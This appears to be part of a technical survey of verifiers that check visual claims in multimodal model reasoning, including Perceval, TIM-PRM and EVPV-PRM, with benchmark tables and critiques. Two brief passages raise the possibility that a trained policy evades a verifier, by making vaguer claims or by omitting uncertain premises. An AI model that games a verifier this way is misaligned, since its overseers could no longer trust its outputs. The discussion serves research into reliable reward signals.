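To build the training data, Min and colleagues selected questions mostly from visual search, where the answer depends on finding a small object in a large image, and added a few from mathematics and other areas. Qwen2.5-VL models wrote three responses to each question, and Gemini-2.5-Pro checked these claim by claim for statements that contradict the image. The group then trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL to imitate Gemini's analyses and its lists of contradictory statements.

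The errors come from the same family of models that Perceval later supervises, so they should be realistic. But Min and colleagues don't report how many false claims Perceval finds or how many true ones it rejects. The evidence that it works is indirect, based on improvements in the policies it supervised.

#### A small penalty on the false words

Perceval's first use is in training a policy with GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same advantage A. This number is positive if the solution earned more than the average for its group and negative if it earned less. Min and colleagues lower it for tokens inside a false claim:

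A′ = A − αm|A|,

where m is 1 for tokens in a false claim and 0 elsewhere, and α is 0.1.

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and four are right, so each right solution has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If a wrong solution contains the false sentence about the bar, the tokens in that sentence get −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. If the question is only whether the quantity grew, the same sentence may appear in a right solution, where its tokens get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Training then still reinforces the false sentence, but slightly less than the rest of the solution.

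Raising the penalty from α = 0.1 to α = 0.3 lowered the 3B policy's score on V\*, a visual search benchmark, from 83.3% to 78.5%, which is below the 80.1% it scored without a penalty. Min and colleagues think the strong penalty does harm because it also applies to harmless words in a false claim, such as "the" and "bar". But V\* has only 191 questions, so the gain from 80.1% to 83.3% amounts to six questions. The group also chose α by comparing scores on some of the benchmarks it uses for its main results, which probably inflates those results a little.

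The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus Perceval's penalty.

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| MathVision | 23.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| MathVista | 65.1% | 65.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| ChartQA | 83.3% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 84.4% |

During this training, Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to perception questions and used ordinary GRPO for mathematics. The three-point gains on MathVision are therefore a sign that better perception can carry over to other tasks. The gains on MathVista are too small to add much evidence.

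On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the penalty helped the 3B policy and slightly hurt the 7B one. The size of the 3B gain is uncertain because the comparison of penalty strengths lists 85.0% for what appears to be the same model, which would reduce the gain from 3.2 points to 1.7. These results don't establish that Perceval makes policies read charts better.

A policy could also learn to avoid being flagged by Perceval without becoming more accurate, for example by making vaguer claims. Min and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because the share of responses that Perceval flagged fell at first and then levelled off. But a policy that had learned a few evasions early on could produce the same curve. Human checks of a sample of the responses that Perceval accepted would be better evidence.

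#### Cutting and regenerating

Perceval can also repair solutions without further training the policy. When it finds a false claim, the system deletes that claim and everything after it, then has the policy continue from what remains. Perceval checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until Perceval finds no error or the cycle reaches a fixed limit. In the chart example, the system would keep step 1, delete the rest, and have the policy read this year's bar again.

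Perceval only removes text, whereas GM-PRM writes the corrected step itself and so can add a new misreading. A false alarm from Perceval therefore removes a true statement, which the policy may well write again. But the loop can't help if Perceval misses a misreading or if the policy repeats it every time.

A variant adds a short remark after the cut explaining what was wrong with the deleted claim. The table compares both versions with majority vote for the 3B policy. The limit is the number of solutions in the vote or the maximum number of rounds in the loops. BLINK is a set of basic visual tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer.

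| Method | V\*, limit 8 | V\*, limit 16 | BLINK, limit 8 | BLINK, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.9% | 85.9% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Cut and regenerate | 88.0% | 89.5% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| Cut, add a remark and regenerate | 88.0% | 88.5% | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The simple loop beats the vote by 3.7 points (seven questions) on V\* with a limit of 16, and by about one point on BLINK. Including the remark doesn't improve the results. Min and colleagues suggest this may be because the policy saw few examples of such self-correction in training. The vote stops improving after eight solutions, as expected if the policy keeps making the same mistakes. The loop still improves slightly because it removes those mistakes one at a time.

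The two methods use different amounts of compute. The loop often stops early and rewrites only part of a solution, but it runs Perceval in every round. The comparison also leaves out charts and mathematics, where later steps depend more on the values the policy reads.

### Who decides what the image shows

All four methods depend on a stronger model to supply or check the visual errors.

| Method | Source of the visual errors | Stronger model | Most common images or questions in training |
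|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers by Ong and colleagues | Models' own mistakes | o4-mini | Abstract puzzles |
| URSA verifier | Models' own mistakes and inserted errors | Gemini-1.5-Flash, for the inserted errors | Mathematics |
| Perception-Judge | Inserted | GPT-5 | General questions about images |
| Perceval | Models' own mistakes | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Visual search |

The stronger model's misreadings do more damage when its task is to find errors. If Gemini-2.5-Pro overlooks a false claim, Perceval learns to accept similar claims. This could happen often, since Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller model from the same generation, missed many of the perception errors in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues.

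Inserting an error is easier, because the model only has to change a true statement. The resulting labels are therefore likely to be more accurate, provided that the original solution describes the image correctly, which a correct final answer doesn't guarantee.

But inserted errors may be easier to spot than models' own misreadings. GPT-5 or Gemini selects the detail to change, and a changed colour or count can be obvious. Models' own misreadings tend to occur where the image is hard to read, such as where a bar ends between two gridlines or a label could belong to either of two lines. A verifier trained on inserted errors might therefore learn to look at the image but not to read it more precisely. That would reduce response anchoring more than misreading, which is the pattern in Perception-Judge's results.

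A fair comparison would require training one verifier on inserted errors and another on the same number of natural errors, then testing both on natural misreadings labelled by people. The verifiers described here differ in too many other ways to show which kind of error trains a better verifier.

The choice of training images also matters. Visual search trains Perceval to find a small object and name its colour or position. Reading a bar's height also requires matching it to a scale, and reading a geometry diagram requires working out which label belongs to which line. Training on visual search may help only a little with these tasks, which would fit Perceval's uneven results on ChartQA.

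For charts, developers could label training data without relying on a stronger model to read the images. A program that draws charts for testing verifiers could also produce these labels by comparing the readings in policies' own solutions with the numbers used to draw each chart. This would combine realistic errors with reliable labels. Photographs and scanned diagrams have no such record, so their labels still depend on a person or a model reading the image correctly.

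## Checking visual claims separately from the reasoning

Even a verifier trained on perception errors is given the solution's description of the image along with the image itself. TIM-PRM and EVPV-PRM instead get evidence about the image from a second model that isn't given the solution. If that model reads this year's bar as 50, the verifier can compare that reading with the solution's 60.

### Asking about the image without giving the answer

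TIM-PRM checks a solution one step at a time. It plans what to check, can call another model as a tool to answer questions about the image, and then writes an analysis and a verdict. The other model, Qwen3-VL-30B by default, receives the image and the questions but not the solution.

For step 2 of the misread chart solution, the plan should note that the step depends on the height of the second bar. TIM-PRM would then query the tool with "What is the height of the second bar?" The tool returns 50, but the step uses 60, so TIM-PRM rejects it. Step 3 only subtracts, so TIM-PRM can skip the question and check the arithmetic itself.

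If TIM-PRM asked a leading question, such as "Is the second bar at 60?", it would give the tool the solution's reading of the chart, and the tool might just answer yes. TIM-PRM's developers call their approach independent question asking, and the question in their published example is open. But their prompt doesn't rule out leading questions, and they don't compare verdicts based on open and leading questions.

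The method also depends on the tool reading the image correctly. If the tool also misreads the bar as 60, its answer supports the error. If it reads the bar as 45, TIM-PRM may reject a solution that correctly gives 50. Qwen3-VL-30B also filtered TIM-PRM's training data, so the verifier probably saw few examples in which the tool was wrong and had little chance to learn when to disregard the tool's answer.

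### What TIM-PRM gains

On VisualProcessBench, the 8B version of TIM-PRM has a macro-F1 of 61.7. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it starts from, scores 61.1 without the training or the tool. The gain is much larger for finding the first incorrect step, where the F1 score rises from 17.2 to 26.4. For the 2B version, the score rises from 6.0 to 23.4.

A verifier can get better at finding the first error without catching more misreadings, because it also has to accept every step before the error. Suppose one verifier catches 60% of incorrect steps and wrongly rejects 30% of correct ones, while another catches only 35% but wrongly rejects 10%. With VisualProcessBench's mix of steps, their macro-F1 scores would be almost the same, at 64 and 63. If the first error is in step 4, however, the first verifier would find it 21% of the time and the second 26%. TIM-PRM's improvement could therefore come partly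 from fewer false alarms.

The developers also tried three models as the tool. Macro-F1 was 58.6 with Qwen3-VL-2B, 60.7 with the 8B model and 60.3 with the 30B model. The 8B tool did slightly better than the 30B one, although the developers describe the pattern as consistent improvement with stronger tools. These scores seem to be for the 2B version of TIM-PRM, which also scores 60.3 in the main results.

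The weighting of the training examples made more difference. TIM-PRM scored 56.7 without extra weight on solutions that contain errors, and 60.3 when they were given ten times the weight. Even a verifier with a good tool can accept a false step if it doesn't use the tool to check that step. The developers think the unweighted version had learned to accept most steps because most steps in the training data are correct.

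The 8B version of TIM-PRM asks questions about 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones. The developers interpret the similar rates as a sign that whether it asks depends on the kind of step, such as whether the step reads a chart. But 20.4% is low if misreadings are common. If half of the incorrect steps were perception errors, TIM-PRM could have asked about at most 41% of them. It might still catch some of the others, because they may repeat a value that an earlier question covered and because TIM-PRM also receives the image as input.

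None of these ablations includes the same model trained without the tool, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from asking questions and how much from the training examples.

### Separate judges that still see the claim

Two methods from 2026 split the work between a visual judge and a logical judge without training either. In *VERDICT* (2026), the logical judge may use only the question and the earlier steps. It should therefore accept 60 − 40 = 20 in the misread chart solution and leave the visual judge to check the 60. It is also prompted to lower the score of any step that needs an outside fact. Applied strictly, this rule would penalize the last step of the correct solution, because the question doesn't include the fact that percentage growth is the increase divided by last year's value.

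The visual judge in *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) receives a step's claim before scoring whether it matches the image. This leaves the judge open to response anchoring, which TIM-PRM's open questions are meant to prevent. All the judges in the method are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also generates the solutions, so they may misread images in the same ways.

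### Extracting the facts once

EVPV, the method in *Grounding the Score*, extracts facts from the image once and uses them to check every solution to the question. It asks the policy to attach to each step the visual premise that the step relies on, or to mark the step as not needing the image. For the misread chart solution, the list would be:

- Last year's bar stands at 40.
- This year's bar stands at 60.

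A second model, the extractor, sees only the image and the question. It lists numbers, parts of the figure, and relations between objects, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For this chart, it might report 40 and 50, both with a confidence of 0.95.

A matching rule then gives each of the M premises a support value pⱼ. A premise that matches an extracted number gets that number's confidence, and one without a match gets 0. If the program can't interpret a premise, its support is 0.5. The reliability of the solution is close to the geometric mean of these values:

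r = exp[(1/M) Σ log(ε + pⱼ)], with ε = 10⁻⁶.

A single unsupported premise usually brings r close to zero. With support values of 0.95 and 0, the misread solution has r ≈ 0.001, while a solution that reads both bars correctly has r = 0.95.

A step verifier scores each step between −1 and +1. EVPV multiplies the scores of the steps that list a premise by

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

and leaves the other scores unchanged. For the correct solution α is 0.99, so the scores hardly change. For the misread one it is 0.007, which brings the scores of both visual steps close to zero, including that of step 1, which read its bar correctly. The study acknowledges this weakness and suggests calculating reliability for each step in future work.

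The developers trained a verifier for this method, EVPV-PRM, on 19,490 solutions from VisualPRM400K. They trained the extractor on 26,454 images and questions, using facts that Qwen3-VL-235B wrote with access to correct solutions. Both models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their training data consists of geometry problems and tables, with no dedicated chart set.

### What counts as a match

The matching rule can miss an obvious misreading. It accepts a number in the premise if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the number in the premise. For a bar at 50, any reading between about 43.5 and 58.8 passes, while a reading of 60 just fails because the difference is 16.7% of 60. If last year's value was 40, the accepted readings give a growth of anywhere from 9% to 47%.

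It can also reject a correct reading because the premise and the extractor name the object differently. Two names count as the same only if they share at least half of their distinct words. "This year's bar" and "second bar" share only one word, so a correct reading of 50 would get no support if the policy used one name and the extractor used the other.

The published formula for relations ignores the order of the objects. If the extractor finds that this year's bar is taller than last year's, the claim that last year's bar is taller than this year's gets just as much support, because it contains the same words. Wrong relations were also the hardest type of perception error for most of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested.

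### What the scaling rule can change

If α is 0.1, the rule shrinks a score of +0.9 for a false visual claim to +0.09. When the verifier correctly rejects the claim with a score of −0.9, the rule shrinks that to −0.09, so it weakens correct rejections as much as mistaken approvals.

For best-of-N selection, EVPV converts each step score to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean of these numbers across the solution. The table shows this calculation for four-step solutions to the chart question in which only the first two steps list a premise.

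| Solution | Verifier's step scores | Final score without scaling | Final score with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the bar as 60, error missed | All +0.9 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Misreads the bar as 60, error caught | −0.9 for step 2, others +0.9 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Correct, verifier confident | All +0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct, verifier unsure | All +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Scaling helps when the verifier misses the misreading, because it turns a tie at 0.95 into a clear win for the confidently scored correct solution. But when the verifier catches the misreading, scaling raises the bad solution's score from 0.46 to 0.69, enough to beat the correct solution that received an uncertain score. Without scaling, that correct solution would have won.

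EVPV could avoid this problem by applying the factor only to positive scores, or by giving a step a negative score when the extracted facts contradict it. For the second option, it would need to distinguish a contradiction from a missing fact. It currently gives both a support value of 0, although only a contradiction, such as "the bar is at 50" when the step reads the bar as 60, is evidence against the step.

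### Why the step judgments improve

EVPV-PRM reaches a macro-F1 of 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. The EVPV-PRM study compares this with 61.7 for TIM-PRM and 62.0 for VisualPRM, the scores reported in those models' original papers. But VisualPRM scored only 55.9 when the TIM-PRM study retested it, so TIM-PRM is probably closer to EVPV-PRM than the comparison suggests.

EVPV also improves the overall scores of other judges.

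| Judge | Alone | With EVPV | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 | 1.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 | 6.9 |

Some scores on individual parts of the benchmark fell. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.1 points on WeMath, and Qwen3-VL-30B lost 2.3 on MMMU.

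According to the published formulas, the scaling rule can't have produced any of these gains. VisualProcessBench measures only whether a judge accepts or rejects a step, and EVPV accepts a step if the step's score is above zero. Since α is always positive, scaling never changes a score's sign, so it never changes a verdict. But EVPV also adds the extracted facts to the judges' prompts, so the gains seem to come from showing the judges those facts.

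One result doesn't fit this explanation. When the developers varied the value of r at which α is one half from 0.3 to 0.7, EVPV-PRM's macro-F1 moved between 66.7 and 67.5. By the formulas, it shouldn't have changed. Random variation between runs could explain the small differences, or the code may differ from the published rule. Testing EVPV with the facts in the prompt but without the scaling would settle the question, but the developers don't report this ablation. They also don't explain where they got the lists of premises for VisualProcessBench, whose solutions other models had already written without such lists.

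Qwen3-VL-235B gains the most in the table, even though the extractor is a much smaller model that learned from Qwen3-VL-235B's output. The larger model could presumably read most of these facts itself, yet it still benefits from a list made without the solution, as one would expect if response anchoring was hurting its judgments. But the extractor also learned which facts matter from examples written with the correct solution at hand, so the list may help just by pointing to the right details.

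The study also changed some of the facts at random, and macro-F1 fell steadily for every judge tested as the share of changed facts grew. The table shows how other changes to the facts affected EVPV-PRM, which kept the image throughout.

| Facts given to EVPV-PRM | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 67.5 |
| A caption instead of separate facts | 63.4 |
| None | 62.1 |
| Facts shuffled so that they no longer fit together | 59.8 |
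| Facts deliberately dropped | 35.8 |

This is good evidence that EVPV-PRM uses the facts, but it may rely on them too much. It does worse with shuffled facts than with no facts, although it could have checked them against the image. Errors in the extractor's description can therefore still mislead a verifier that no longer relies on the solution's description.

Dropping some facts from the list lowers the score far more than leaving out the whole list. A judge that rejected about 85% of steps at random would also score around 35.8, so EVPV-PRM may treat an incomplete list as complete and reject every claim that isn't on it. The "none" result is uncertain, because another variant that kept the image but removed the extracted facts scored 64.1.

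### Choosing among eight solutions

The table compares the accuracy of best-of-8 selection with VisualPRM and EVPV-PRM for three InternVL2.5 policies. VisualPRM's result comes first.

| Benchmark | 8B policy | 26B policy | 38B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.5% / 76.3% | 73.1% / 79.6% | 73.9% / 83.5% |
| MathVision | 25.7% / 22.1% | 29.6% / 28.1% | 35.2% / 37.6% |
| MathVerse, vision-only | 35.8% / 29.5% | 39.1% / 32.5% | 46.7% / 47.7% |
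| WeMath | 36.5% / 37.5% | 40.8% / 42.1% | 46.2% / 50.0% |
| LogicVista | 43.8% / 45.3% | 51.0% / 51.7% | 53.7% / 58.7% |
| MMMU | 60.2% / 67.8% | 63.9% / 69.3% | 69.0% / 72.3% |
| Average | 45.1% / 46.4% | 49.6% / 50.5% | 54.1% / 58.3% |

The averages here are recalculated from the six benchmarks because the study's printed averages cover different sets. Its averages for the unaided policies leave out MMMU, while those for VisualPRM seem to come from the original paper, where Wang and colleagues also included DynaMath. On these six benchmarks, a single solution averages 36.7%, 41.1% and 48.5% for the three policies. EVPV-PRM adds 9.4 to 9.8 points to these averages, and VisualPRM adds 5.6 to 8.4.

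For the two smaller policies, EVPV-PRM's lead depends on MathVista and MMMU. Over the other four benchmarks, it trails VisualPRM by 1.9 points with the 8B policy and 1.5 with the 26B policy. *Grounding the Score* reports that the gains are largest on visually demanding benchmarks, but EVPV-PRM trails most on the vision-only version of MathVerse, where even the question is printed inside the image. The gap there is more than six points for both policies.

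The extracted facts are about as accurate on MathVerse as on the other benchmarks, so poor extraction doesn't obviously explain the result there. The smaller policies may write worse premises when they have to read the question from the image, but the study doesn't test this.

The two verifiers also chose from different solutions. VisualPRM's results come from Wang and colleagues, while for EVPV, the policies write new solutions that include the premises. EVPV's prompt also asks for a different line of reasoning in each of the eight attempts, which could give EVPV-PRM more correct solutions to choose from. The study lists pass@N as a metric but doesn't include it in any table, and it doesn't report majority vote.

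The scaling rule seems to add little here too. The study also ranked solutions by how far into each one the first rejected step comes. Scaling can't affect this ranking, since it never turns an accepted step into a rejected one. For each policy, this ranking was only about 0.4 points less accurate than the geometric mean over the five benchmarks with results for both methods. Most of EVPV-PRM's gain therefore doesn't require scaling, although the study doesn't report results for the geometric mean without it.

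### Missing premises and wrong facts

EVPV can check only the premises that the policy lists. If the solution that misreads the chart marks step 2 as not needing the image, the 60 never enters the calculation of r. The remaining premise, 40, is correct, so α stays at 0.99. EVPV-PRM can still reject step 2 by comparing it with the image and the extracted facts, but the reliability score doesn't reflect the error.

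The developers checked 1,780 steps from 415 solutions and found that the policies failed to list a premise for 5.9% of the 1,305 steps that needed the image. The share was 10.6% for the 8B policy, 4.9% for the 26B one and 1.2% for the 38B one. The larger models seem to omit fewer premises mainly because they follow instructions better.

The check counts a step as complete if it lists any premise. A step that uses readings from two bars but lists only one would pass, even if the other reading was wrong. The prompt makes such cases more likely because it specifies one claim per step. The study doesn't report whether steps with misreadings are more likely than others to leave out their premises.

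Omitted premises could become a bigger problem if EVPV's scores were used as a training reward. The developers argue that the policy has little incentive to omit them, because an independent verifier produces the base scores. But a policy that lists no premises also avoids having its positive scores reduced, so training could teach it to stop listing uncertain premises. The study doesn't test this because it doesn't train its policies.

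The extractor also makes errors. Annotators checked its output for 534 images and found that 82.2% of the facts it listed were correct, and that it listed 91.5% of the facts a solution needed.

| Type of fact | Listed facts that are right | Needed facts that it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 83.2% | 90.4% |
| Relations | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Parts of a figure | 88.7% | 94.9% |

These rates exclude another 66 images whose output was missing or invalid. For the remaining images, the extractor listed about seven facts per image, and on average 1.3 of them were wrong.

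Suppose a solution relies on three visual premises, about the average in the developers' check of the policies' lists. If the extractor finds each premise with 91.5% probability, independently of the others, it misses at least one 23% of the time. In those cases, even a solution with no visual errors would get an r of about 0.01, and its visual steps would lose almost all their scores.

Missing facts may not change which solution wins, because all eight solutions are checked against the same list and could lose support for the same premise. A wrong fact is more harmful. If the extractor reads this year's bar as 60 instead of 50, every solution that makes the same mistake gets full support, and every solution with the correct value is scaled down. EVPV's tests used an extractor from a different model family than the policies, which may make shared misreadings less common.

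### The cost of a separate check

*Grounding the Score* presents EVPV as an alternative to TIM-PRM that needs less computation, because EVPV extracts the facts once per image, while TIM-PRM can send questions to a tool at any step. The study counts one judging call per step for both methods and assumes TIM-PRM calls the tool for about 21% of steps.

For eight solutions of 9.4 steps each, the average length in VisualProcessBench, both methods need about 75 judging calls. TIM-PRM adds about 16 questions, for a total of 91 calls. EVPV adds one extraction, for a total of 76, which is about 16% fewer. TIM-PRM could avoid repeating some questions by storing the answers, since several solutions to the same problem often need the same value.

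The number of calls is only a rough guide to how long each method takes. TIM-PRM writes a plan and an analysis for each step, which takes longer than returning a probability. EVPV has the policy write its premises as well as its solution. The study gives formulas for these times but no measurements in seconds.

VisualPRM takes much less computing time than either, since it needs only one pass per solution, and the time saved could be used to sample more solutions. A fair comparison would give each method the same computing time and report accuracy alongside majority vote and pass@N.
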